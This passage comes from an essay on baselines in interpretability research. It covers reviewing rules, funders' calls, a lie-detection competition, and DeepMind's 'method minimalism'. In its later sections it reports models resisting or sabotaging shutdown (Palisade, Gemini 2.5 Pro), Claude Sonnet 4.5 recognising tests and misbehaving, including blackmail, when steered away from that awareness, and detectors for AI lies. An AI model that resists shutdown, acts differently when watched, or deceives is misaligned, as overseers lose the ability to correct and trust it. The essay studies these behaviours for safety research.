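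The big conferences' written rules also put less weight on novelty than their critics might suggest. NeurIPS and ICML both tell reviewers that originality doesn't necessarily require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". ICLR tells reviewers that failing to reach the state of the art (SOTA) isn't in itself grounds for rejection. If reviewers reward new methods and wins over existing ones, as insiders report, they are departing from their instructions. ACL's organisers acknowledged in *Reviewing Advice* (2021) that some reviewers at earlier conferences had "placed too much emphasis on SOTA performance" and had given low scores to any system that fell short.

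Rogers and colleagues tried to counter this by splitting the overall score into one for soundness, meaning how well the evidence supports the claims, and one for excitement. A reviewer could then record that a paper that beat a strong baseline by a small margin was sound but unexciting. ACL Rolling Review still uses both scores, along with an overall recommendation that can take either into account.

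### Unreasonable requests for baselines

Reviewers can also ask for too much. ACL Rolling Review publishes a list of common but poor reasons to criticise a paper, several of which concern comparisons:

- The results don't beat the state of the art, although the authors never claimed that they would.
- The method is too simple.
- The authors could have run some extra experiment.
- The authors should have compared their method with a closed model, one whose developer doesn't release its weights.

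Both these warnings and the instruction to look for weak baselines follow from the principle that a paper needs enough evidence for its own claims. Suppose a reviewer tells the detector team to compare its method with prompting a closed commercial model. The request is fair if the team claims to have found the best way for a developer to catch false answers, because the developer could buy that service instead. But if the team claims only that one open model's activations distinguish true answers from false ones, the commercial model's score is irrelevant. A reviewer can test any request by asking whether some possible result of the experiment would change the paper's conclusion.

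Requiring a new method to beat every baseline is a particularly poor rule. If the method is exactly as good as ten baselines and the ranking is random, it comes first only one time in eleven. Each baseline a reviewer adds lowers its chances further, even if the method has another advantage, such as running faster.

Several rules limit such demands. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to name the methods they think are missing rather than complain about "recent baselines", and Rogers and colleagues asked for full citations. Authors don't have to compare against work published less than three months before the submission deadline. Reviewers who see a paper again after revision shouldn't raise new issues unless the revision created them. ICML suggests about three to five questions per review and wants reviewers to ask only those whose answers would probably matter.

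Since October 2024, authors in the ACL system have also been able to report poor reviews, including those that make unjustified requests for extra experiments or closed models. An author who left out an obvious baseline could misuse this by reporting a fair request for it. The area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees the others, judges each report, so reviewers can protect themselves by explaining which claim the missing baseline would test.

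### Room for negative results

Authors will be more willing to run strong baselines if they can publish the result when the baseline wins. NeurIPS made "Negative Results" a contribution type for 2026, but with strict requirements. Authors must analyse why something failed, and the finding must contradict a widely held understanding and change how people approach an important question.

The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues would have a good chance under these criteria, because many researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to help. The detector team would find it much harder to publish a tie between its method and a text classifier, since nobody had expectations about that method. By contrast, ACL Rolling Review's list of poor criticisms includes "The results are negative" and "The results are not surprising". Under those rules, reviewers shouldn't hold the tie against the team,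 although they could still find the paper unexciting.

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine learning conferences. They argued that conferences sometimes accept, and even highlight, misleading or flawed papers, but lack a good process for correcting them. To show how the track might work, they included a sample submission criticising a paper that ICLR had selected for an oral presentation that year.

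NeurIPS didn't include refutations among its five contribution types for 2026. The nearest equivalent is "Negative Results", whose guidelines don't mention the proposal. A paper of that type is expected to change how a whole community approaches an important question, and a useful refutation could fail to meet that standard. For example, a critic who found a badly tuned baseline in one moderately well-known paper could correct the record without having such a broad effect.

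### What interpretability workshops ask for

Many interpretability papers appear first at workshops, whose organisers can set subject-specific rules that a large conference can't. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS invited all submissions "that convincingly argue for why they further the field". Their July announcement mentioned neither baselines nor negative results, and referred authors to the workshop's website for more information. An August reminder emphasised that the scope had expanded to cover any work that improves people's ability to understand models. As with other claim-based rules, the strength of this standard is that a team could convincingly argue that a careful null result furthers the field. Its weakness is that a team with a new tool doesn't have to show that a linear probe would have done worse.

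For the next workshop, the announcement *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work ranging from new methods to applications, evaluations and theory. The workshop accepted work at any stage and was non-archival, so a paper there doesn't count as a formal publication. Researchers with a null result could present it without first completing the deeper analysis that NeurIPS requires, but they would get less career credit for it. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme partly around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches", so the organisers knew that researchers disagree about how to judge the field's progress. The previous workshop had attracted more than 600 people.

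BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, has gone further by announcing, in its 2026 *Call for Papers*, a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results. The organisers encouraged authors to add controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes, and test whether the results hold on other datasets and models. A re-test of autoencoders on a randomly initialised model, like the one Heap and colleagues ran, would fit this track well.

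A related reproducibility challenge from BlackboxNLP (2026) lists baselines among the things participants can revisit in a chosen paper. The organisers explain that critical studies of interpretability often lack a suitable venue because their scope is narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to fill this gap at the main conferences. A small workshop is less prestigious, but it can find reviewers who know which baselines a paper on steering or probing should have included. On a neighbouring topic, the organisers of an ICML workshop on how AI agents fail invited "strong negative results" among proposed repairs.

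### Whether the rules change papers

There is little evidence that any of these rules improves baselines. The closest experiments measured the quality of reviews. *LazyReview* (2025) studied "lazy thinking", the habit of dismissing papers with shortcuts like those on ACL Rolling Review's list. In a controlled experiment, reviews revised after feedback on this habit were more comprehensive and actionable than reviews written without it. Ellington and colleagues cite a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which automated feedback also made reviews more informative. Both results suggest that reviewers respond to specific prompting, but a better review doesn't always lead to a better-tuned baseline in the final paper.

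At least in the invented model, a small change in what reviewers notice could make honest tuning the better choice. If a reminder about tuning raised the share of neglected baselines that reviewers notice from 20% to 35%, the chance of acceptance for an author who neglected the baseline would fall from 0.50 to 0.425, slightly below the 0.44 for honest tuning.

Conferences could fairly easily measure the effect of asking reviewers about the baseline's tuning by showing the question to a random half of them and comparing the final versions of the papers each half reviewed. Outsiders could run a weaker study without permission, because ICML makes the reviews of accepted papers public. They could count how often reviewers requested a baseline, how often authors added it, and how often the addition shrank the new method's lead. That sample would include few rejected papers, since ICML publishes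 their reviews only when the authors agree.

Growth in submissions is making reviewers' work harder. According to Ellington and colleagues, submissions to ICLR rose 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The publisher Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, over 30% more than the year before. ACL Rolling Review (2026) describes a "reviewing crisis" in which submissions are growing much faster than the number of people able to review them. It received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. It now limits each author to 20 submissions, and to five as first or joint first author.

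These limits may reduce the load, but reviewers still won't have the several hours needed to build and tune a competing method. Nearly all the rules on baselines depend on a reviewer noticing that something is missing, so they will probably become less effective as reviewers have less time for each paper.

### Automated baselines

Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build the missing baseline. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 five attempts at each of 36 prediction tasks from published deep learning papers in the natural sciences. In each attempt, Claude received training data and unlabelled test inputs and wrote a script to predict the test labels. It could not use pretrained weights, and its only network access was the connection to the language model itself. A separate program held the true labels and scored the predictions.

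The median baseline recovered 95.5% of the published method's gain over a trivial predictor, and on 12 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because a few baselines did badly.

Claude produced scorable predictions in only 157 of the 180 attempts, and 16 tasks had at least one failure. Counting failures as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. All six tasks with a strength below 0.5 had at least one failed attempt. Their scores are hard to interpret because the published method may have been difficult to match, or Claude may have struggled with the data. A weak automatic baseline should therefore give a reviewer little confidence in the published method, though a strong one is still informative.

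Ellington and colleagues also told Claude to read the task documentation, which gave the published score for most tasks. The test labels stayed hidden, but Claude could compare its validation score with this target to judge whether to keep improving. In two of the longer runs in a separate experiment, Claude used the published scores to estimate its own test score.

Another experiment on nine tasks suggests that this wasn't the main reason for its success. Ellington and colleagues replaced the documentation with a bare description of the data. The median strength was 0.88 when Claude also had the paper's text and 0.82 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during its own training. But the median fell to 0.17 when it had no training data for the task, so it was mostly learning from the data rather than recalling answers.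 It could still have remembered which kind of model worked well.

The sample contained only papers with public data, and none was about AI safety or interpretability, so we can't infer from the results how strong the baselines in those fields are.

### What interpretability would need

Some interpretability papers would suit automated baselines with few changes. A paper on detecting false answers or harmful requests already has labels, a held-out test and a score. The main obstacle is access to the model under study. Ellington and colleagues excluded pretrained weights because these might have been trained on the test data, but an agent that had to build a linear probe or write a competing prompt would need the language model and usually a graphics processor. The agent shouldn't see the paper's own results.

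Many other claims would first have to be restated as predictions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose the Spanish masculine for a doctor whose gender the English sentence leaves open. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron might then represent either doctors or men, since both descriptions fit all the data. Only a sentence about someone who is a doctor or a man but not both, such as a male nurse, can distinguish the two descriptions.

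Authors could turn this into a scored task. They would use their description of the neuron to predict how active it is on new sentences, and an agent would try to predict the same activity with something simpler, such as word counts. If word counts did as well, the description would add little to what readers could learn from the words alone.

Causal claims need a different kind of baseline. If a paper reports that amplifying a latent makes a model refuse requests, an agent could look for a simpler change with the same effect, such as adding a difference-in-means vector, changing the prompt, or even adding a random vector of the same size. Lee and colleagues list three common weaknesses of such claims: the change affects other behaviours too, it works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or several different features can produce the same effect. The agent could check for the first two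 by measuring side effects and consistency for both the paper's method and the simpler alternative, and its search for alternatives would directly test for the third.

However, a text classifier might predict every refusal without revealing anything about how the model decides to refuse, so the fairest baselines for claims about mechanism are other explanations of the mechanism and random controls. Claims that a tool gives researchers better ideas would be even harder for an agent to score alone, because testing them would require giving people the same problem with and without the tool.

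Confidentiality limits who could run these checks during review. ACL Rolling Review forbids reviewers to give confidential material to outside services that may retain it, and ICML forbids them to use submitted code for any purpose other than reviewing. Authors could run an automatic baseline before submitting and include the script, but they could rerun it until it produced a weak baseline. A conference could prevent this by running the agent itself, on a system that doesn't retain the papers.

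Someone should test such an agent on interpretability tasks that already have strong baselines before relying on it. The 113 probing datasets would be a good start, because an agent that found only a last-token probe there would have missed the stronger, attention-pooled one. But Claude or a similar model may have been trained on that study, so a convincing test would also need new tasks whose best baselines are unpublished.

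## What funders ask for

Funders can require a baseline comparison before the work starts, whereas reviewers see it only after the researchers have run the experiments and spent the money. Funders can also pay someone to do the comparison well and make later grants depend on the result. If the hypothetical team needed a grant to build its false-answer detector, the funder could require a comparison with the text classifier and pay to tune the classifier.

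If a grant pays for the baseline, the team can't use cost as an excuse for leaving it out. The team also keeps the money if the baseline classifier does as well as the team's detector, so it has less to gain from a weak comparison than an author facing reviewers. But a funder that promises more money for beating the baseline gives grantees a reason to weaken it, at least if they tune their own baselines.

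### Schmidt Sciences' two calls

In a 2026 pilot programme on interpretability, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for work lasting one to three years. The programme aimed to detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer them away from it. Schmidt Sciences asked for "interpretability tools that outperform baselines that do not rely on access to weights", because this would show that researchers can use what they know about a model's internals.

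For detection, a baseline could be a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the answer is a lie. Schmidt Sciences was especially interested in steering methods that beat prompting and traditional fine-tuning.

The two probing studies compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, but the requirement doesn't cover that comparison. A sparse autoencoder could outperform a prompted judge, do worse than a linear probe, and still meet the requirement as written, because the probe also needs access to the model's internals. Applicants would have to include both baselines to show that the autoencoder is worth its complexity.

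Even the prompted judge may be hard to beat. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the trained detectors barely beat prompted ones, and larger prompted models often did better than the trained detectors.

Schmidt Sciences excluded work on new training objectives for sparse autoencoders unless it also measured their effect on monitoring or steering, so lowering reconstruction error alone did not qualify. It welcomed negative results on steering, particularly evidence that fine-tuning consistently outperforms methods inspired by interpretability. It also told applicants that it would not use progress meetings to evaluate grantees.

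If the pilot showed "signs of meaningful progress", Schmidt Sciences might invest significantly more in the area. Judging progress by the best result alone would be risky. Suppose the pilot funds 20 projects, none of the new methods is really better than its baseline, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Trying to replicate the best result on fresh data before expanding the programme would remove most of this risk.

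Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier of its broader Science of Trustworthy AI call and from $1 million to over $5 million in another. Its list of common reasons why proposals are uncompetitive includes vague methods in place of "concrete activities, experiments, analyses, and baselines" and not explaining what the researchers would learn if the project failed. An applicant could satisfy both points by naming a weak baseline, so this condition is milder than the one in the interpretability call. The accompanying Schmidt Sciences research agenda includes the open question of when interventions on a model's internal features have advantages over training its behaviour directly.

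### A hidden test for lie detectors

Schmidt Sciences also supported a competition in which the people who built the detectors had no control over the test. Its partners were Cadenza Labs, a lie-detection research group, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a Northeastern University service for running remote experiments on large open models. According to Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *AI Interpretability*, the blinded design forces teams to reveal deceptive behaviours they don't know about in advance.

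In Cadenza Labs' lie-detection competition, red teams created sets of lies and honest answers, and blue teams built detectors. In its call for red teams, *Red Team*, Cadenza Labs said the central question was which methods best detect lies and how much white-box access (access to a model's weights and activations) adds to black-box tools. Each red team could earn $25,000 and up to $2,000 in compute, and had to keep its data private until the competition ended. According to the competition's official page, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine teams produced the data and the prize pool for detectors was $50,000. The hidden test data may therefore have cost up to $243,000, nearly five times the prize pool.

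According to EleutherAI (2026), an AI research group that entered the competition, black-box detectors could read each conversation, question the suspect model, and consult a smaller trusted model. White-box detectors could also read the suspect model's internals. To win a placement prize, entrants had to outperform all four of the organisers' baselines.

During July 2026, teams could test their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The table shows average AUROC across three model families.

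| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' language-model judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best linear probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's black-box detector | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box detector | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

EleutherAI's white-box detector scored 0.187 higher than the organisers' judge and 0.019 higher than EleutherAI's own black-box detector. By the strength ratio, with 0.50 as the floor, the judge recovers 58% of the white-box detector's advantage over guessing, and the black-box detector recovers 96%. The funder offered prizes for black-box methods, which gave rival teams a reason to tune the baseline.

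The white-box detector was mostly the same as the black-box one. EleutherAI added a step that showed the suspect model its own conversation and measured how strongly it preferred "no" to "yes" when asked whether its answer was honest. A linear probe contributed only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. The gain of 0.019 is weak evidence that interpretability helped, because most of it could have come from asking the model about its own answer. Another team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with a similarly small gap between tracks, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track.

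Teams had used the data behind these scores to improve their detectors, and could make a new submission every half hour. The final ranking used ten held-out datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the white-box track also scored the suspect model's judgement of its own conversation. The paper's own detector combined two directions in activation space, one of them a difference in means between deceptive and honest role-play. It would have ranked 16th of 30, behind a supervised probe. The same method had done better on Liars' Bench, an earlier set of tests, where on average it ranked lies better than a comparable probe on all four models.

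Other organisers now supply baselines too. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) released baselines with its validation data in July and is accepting entries until 25 October.

### Open Philanthropy's calls

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas. It was interested in baselines because, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), researchers had found few cases where interpretability outperformed black-box methods.

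Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets different conditions for different kinds of research. For practical uses of white-box techniques, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave, projects had to compare the strongest available white-box and black-box methods. This requirement covers both the linear probe and the prompted judge, so it is more complete than Schmidt Sciences' wording. The white-box method did not have to perform better. In one of the funder's examples, Wu and Hilton's work on estimating the probability of rare outputs, the black-box method did better.

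For probes that monitor a model while it runs, the right baseline depended on how many labels were available. Applicants with plenty of labels should fine-tune the monitored model itself as a classifier, while those with few might prompt a model to classify instead. This approach is close to supervision parity.

Open Philanthropy added that a probe can perform worse than the baseline and still be useful if the two work better together. Suppose a prompted judge catches 80% of lies and a probe catches 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Flagging an answer when either one flags it would catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92% of lies. But if each wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the pair wrongly flags about 2%. A fair test would therefore compare the pair with the judge alone, adjusted so that it also flags 2% of honest answers.

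Open Philanthropy set no black-box requirement for research on how models represent concepts. It encouraged applicants to use suitable tests from SAEBench, and to check whether a probe does equally well with random labels or on a randomised model. It also preferred substantially new techniques to small changes that improve an established score.

The funder was also willing to pay for interpretability benchmarks, because researchers disagreed about how to measure progress. It suggested using networks that carry out a known algorithm and testing whether an interpretability method can identify it. A benchmark can influence far more researchers than the funder supports directly, since anyone can use it.

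A separate call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on testing what AI systems can do, mostly uses human performance as the baseline. It lists suitable comparisons, often with both professionals and novices, as desirable but not required. Open Philanthropy also asks, in the section on improving baselines, how to measure the human effort that goes into writing prompts and building the software around a model. An answer would help researchers put equal effort into tuning prompts and other methods.

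### How a funder can choose badly

A funder that asks for the wrong baseline can affect a whole research programme, while a reviewer who does so affects one paper. Open Philanthropy recommended SAEBench in 2025, a year before Chanin's audit found two of the benchmark's measures unreliable. The funder advised grantees to use only suitable tests, which left them some freedom, but they couldn't have known about faults that nobody had yet reported.

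The competition's rules also limited the strength of its black-box methods. Teams could use only one trusted judge, a model with 9 billion parameters, while the suspect models had between 27 and 120 billion. In the first week, a team called yy reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with a stronger judge. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers.) The organisers disqualified the entry, and EleutherAI's white-box detector finished the month at 0.89. The limit makes sense for studying how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but a company that has a strong model it trusts would need to compare white-box tools with that model.

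Funders can also require a test that doesn't measure what they care about. In one part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Al Zami and colleagues tried a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge, and it reached an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama's answers. When they kept only lies and honest answers with identical wording, their role-play directions did no better than random directions on that model. A funder that rewarded the overall score would have been paying for detectors that recognize a phrase rather than lying.

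Detectors can still use shortcuts when true and false responses have identical wording. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then followed each with the same denial of knowledge. Other models could still pick out the false denials with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because they tended to know the same facts as Gemma. A white-box detector that scored 0.75 on these questions might therefore add nothing to a black-box judge.

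Some test models may not be lying at all. *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. A white-box detector would fail on such a model because there is no hidden belief to find, and the funder might wrongly conclude that black-box methods are better. Cadenza Labs tried to prevent this by defining a model's beliefs as the answers it gives consistently when not pressured to lie.

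Short-term tasks are another risk. EleutherAI observed that most of the competition's lies concerned facts a judge could check, whereas a model on a long assignment might deceive people by leaving something out. Iris also left little room to improve on the organisers' judge. A funder that wanted to support methods for detecting subtler deception could end up rewarding methods that check facts.

Applicants may respond to baseline requirements by proposing projects they are confident will beat the baseline. Schmidt Sciences puts more pressure on applicants to do this because it requires them to outperform the baseline, while Open Philanthropy requires only a comparison. Schmidt Sciences' interest in negative results on steering reduces that pressure. Whether baseline requirements discourage exploratory research is a separate dispute.

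### Effects so far

It is too early to judge the Schmidt Sciences grants, because the funder planned to announce its decisions in summer 2026 and even the shortest projects last a year. Some of the projects that Open Philanthropy funded in 2025 should have finished by now, but nobody appears to have compared their baselines with those in similar unfunded work. Such a study would be fairly easy, because Open Philanthropy's call required strong baselines in some areas and not in others. Researchers could check whether baselines improved more where they were required, preferably by comparing each team's papers from before and after its grant.

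The only direct evidence comes from the competition, and mainly from one team. EleutherAI saw yy's high score in the first week and decided to concentrate on black-box methods before learning that the entry broke the rules. Its black-box detector then worked so well that the team saw no point in developing a separate white-box one. Within weeks, a visible, strong baseline had changed what the researchers worked on, but it drew them away from the internals that Schmidt Sciences hoped to make useful.

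## Trying the simple thing first: laboratory teams and mentors

EleutherAI's decision to concentrate on black-box detectors was a choice about what to work on. Reviewers and most funders focus on a later choice, about which comparisons to report. Research teams and mentors have a norm for each choice, and people often confuse the two. The publishing norm is that a paper proposing a new method compares it with a strong simple method. Under the working norm, researchers try simple methods first and build something new only if those fail.

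A team can report a strong baseline without having tried the simple method first, and vice versa. The invented detector team could spend two months on its own design, tune the text classifier properly in the last week and report both scores. Its paper would be fair, but if the classifier's 0.86 was good enough, most of the two months' work was unnecessary. Another team might try a prompt for an hour, see it fail, build something complicated and never mention the prompt. That team worked in a sensible order but left its readers without a comparison. Reporting the prompt's score would only partly fix this, because an hour's work may be enough to decide what to try next but rarely produces a strong baseline.

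### Method minimalism

In its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls this norm "method minimalism". A researcher begins with a proxy task, which is a measurable task where success should indicate progress toward a larger goal. The researcher then tries every method that might work on it, starting with those that are simplest and take the least effort. The team lists prompting, steering, probing, reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and prefill attacks. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team advises spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate.

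The team thinks a new method is justified when the standard ones have failed on an important task. The researcher should then find out why they failed, improve on them, and test the result against them. The publishing norm applies to that last step. The team would welcome a very complicated method that did better on an important task. It objects to complexity mostly for practical reasons, since every addition brings another hyperparameter, more code and more places for bugs, and experiments on the largest models are already slow.

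The advice applies even to researchers who chose a problem because they expected only interpretability to solve it, since they might be wrong and won't know unless they check.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's first case began with a finding by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works through maths problems at a command line and runs a small program to get each one. On the third request, it learns that the next request will shut the machine down. If it complies, it cannot submit its answers.

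The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted Gemini as compliant only if its next action was the request that triggered the shutdown.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and require the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions put allowing the shutdown above everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
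| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

Gemini didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of episodes. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, and just looking at a file first also counted as a failure.

Interpretability methods would have taken a lot of compute on a model of this size, so the researchers read its reasoning. In the version with a warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. This suggested that two instructions conflicted, so the researchers made the prompt clearer. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 episodes, which means its true failure rate is probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper limit). OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes each with the same instructions, and the team stopped there because the simple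 methods had worked.

However, the clearer prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model sometimes took no action, apparently as its way of accepting the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling Gemini how to comply. The last row of the table is better evidence for the team's explanation, since Gemini complied under the original instructions once the conflict was gone.

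Google DeepMind concluded that this environment provides little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, but did not rule one out. It still considered the behaviour a legitimate concern, because an ambiguous instruction to a model acting in the real world could cause an accident.

### Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

In the other case, according to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one, so the tests no longer showed how it would behave elsewhere.

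Anthropic's researchers responded by steering the model away from the idea that it was being tested. They computed a difference in means from just one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team he leads, Nanda gives "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user" as examples of such prompts. The rate of misaligned behaviour was about 8% with the vector subtracted. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions for concepts.

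The case is better evidence for comparing methods than for trying them in order. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Anthropic steered with both autoencoder latents and contrasting prompts. The latents were also useful because those related to evaluations became more active during training, which a single steering vector would have revealed only if somebody had thought to look for it. More realistic tests would have been simpler than steering in principle, but Sonnet 4.5 could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most easy ways of making them.

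The 8% figure simplifies the result, because Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* treats the effects on honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, separately from those on longer audits. Google DeepMind points out that a vector for evaluation awareness might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case steering could cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened here.

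The choice of vector also affects how much misbehaviour a team finds. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. A team that tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most misbehaviour would overstate the rate, just as an author overstates a score by reporting the best of 50 seeds. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, thinks it is a mistake to optimise for misbehaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that even with its awareness of testing suppressed, the model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

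### The expected cost of each order

Two successes don't show that simple methods usually work, but the norm of trying them first doesn't depend on that. Suppose a team has three options for solving one task (all numbers are invented).

| Method | Chance of success | Days needed | Chance per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 3 | 0.13 |
| New method | 0.6 | 60 | 0.01 |

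The team stops as soon as something works. If it goes from simplest to most complicated, the expected number of days is

1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 60 = 28.3

If it starts with the new method and then tries prompting and the probe, it is

60 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 3 = 61.2

The chance that at least one method works is 83%, whichever the team tries first. A team that starts with the simple method has a 58% chance of solving the task within four days. Otherwise, it starts the new method four days later than it could have.

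The general rule follows from comparing two methods, A and B, with chances p and costs c. Starting with A costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B on average, and starting with B costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. A should therefore come first when

p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B

In the example, the new method should be tried before the probe only if it takes less than 4.5 days, and before prompting only if it takes less than 2 days. With the times unchanged, prompting should still come before the new method as long as prompting has more than a 1% chance of success. Simplicity matters in this calculation only because simple methods usually take less time.

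The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and that the team wants only to solve the task. Starting simple is still faster without independence. The probe has a 0.4 chance of success, so even if its failures overlapped with prompting's as much as possible, both would fail at most 60% of the time. Starting simple would then take 39.1 days, compared with 60 days for the new method alone.

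A deadline can make it better to start with the new method. With exactly 60 days available, a team that spends four of them on simple methods no longer has time for the new one, so its chance of success is 58%, compared with 60% if it starts with the new method. The same can be true when the new method has value beyond this task, for example if the team will reuse it on many others, as in the earlier break-even calculation for sparse autoencoders. If the aim is to learn how a model works, a prompt that solves the task may hardly help.

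Dependence between the approaches' chances of success matters more after the first failures, because the team can't tell whether its approaches were bad or the problem is hard. In Nicholas Wu's economic model of this situation (*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, 2026), each approach is either valid or flawed, and a valid one succeeds faster if the problem is easy.

Suppose that half of all approaches are valid and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A day's work on a valid approach succeeds 80% of the time on an easy problem and 10% of the time on a hard one. After one failed day of prompting, the chance that prompting is a valid approach falls from 50% to about 35%. If other approaches then fail and the team concludes that the problem is hard, the chance rises back to about 47%, because one failed day on a hard problem is weak evidence against an approach.

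Wu finds that the best policy in the model alternates between new approaches and ones the solver had abandoned. If the solver knows the difficulty from the start, it never returns to an abandoned approach. A team following method minimalism should therefore often treat "prompting failed" as a provisional conclusion. A researcher who would rather build something new has an incentive to accept that conclusion after one careless prompt, so tuning parity is a problem for this working norm too.

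### When every part has to work

The best-known essay on ordering research tasks, Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), deals with a different problem. It considers a project whose parts must all succeed, such as a proof that needs several intermediate results. Work on the easy parts is mostly wasted if a hard part later turns out to be impossible, so Steinhardt recommends doing first whatever provides the most information per unit of time.

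In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures become apparent only at the end, starting with the easy task saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, and starting with the hard one saves 0.6 × 30 = 18. The easy task should go first. But if a failure can show up at any moment, with a constant risk per hour, the rate of failure for a task with success probability p and duration T is

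λ = ln(1/p) / T

This is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task goes first by a small margin. Steinhardt accepts that both assumptions are somewhat wrong and that real estimates are much rougher than these.

A team choosing among methods needs only one to succeed, so it first tries those likely to succeed quickly, while a team whose parts must all work first tests those likely to fail quickly. Both rules favor running baselines first. A researcher who hopes to publish a new method needs several things to be true, including that no simple method already solves the task. In the earlier example, that is true 42% of the time and takes at most four days to check, which gives a failure rate of about 0.22 per day. The new method takes 60 days and succeeds 60% of the time, which gives a failure rate of about 0.0085 per day. Even a researcher committed to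 the new method should therefore run the baselines first, because each day spent on them is about 25 times as likely to show that the project is pointless.

Steinhardt also recommends finding a ceiling on how well a system could do. A researcher might replace one difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by using the test data. If the system still barely beats the baseline, building the real component is unlikely to be worthwhile.

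He is less willing than most people to treat a failed experiment as final. A single attempt may test 0.1% of the ways to implement an idea, so he wants to know why it failed before ruling the idea out. This is a higher standard than DeepMind's post sets for moving on from a simple method, and it would slow a team down. It makes most sense when the next option takes months.

Most of the evidence that such rules speed up research is personal experience. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting his approach and afterward finished a project every four months on average, but he also says other changes contributed.

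### What mentors teach

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, turned the same idea into a fixed order of work in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). He quotes Steinhardt's principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible and remarks that a single message to a chatbot can sometimes do it. To get a model to do something, researchers should try these steps in order and skip one only for a very strong reason:

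1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and revise the prompt to correct the mistakes.
2. Add one to ten good examples to the prompt by hand.
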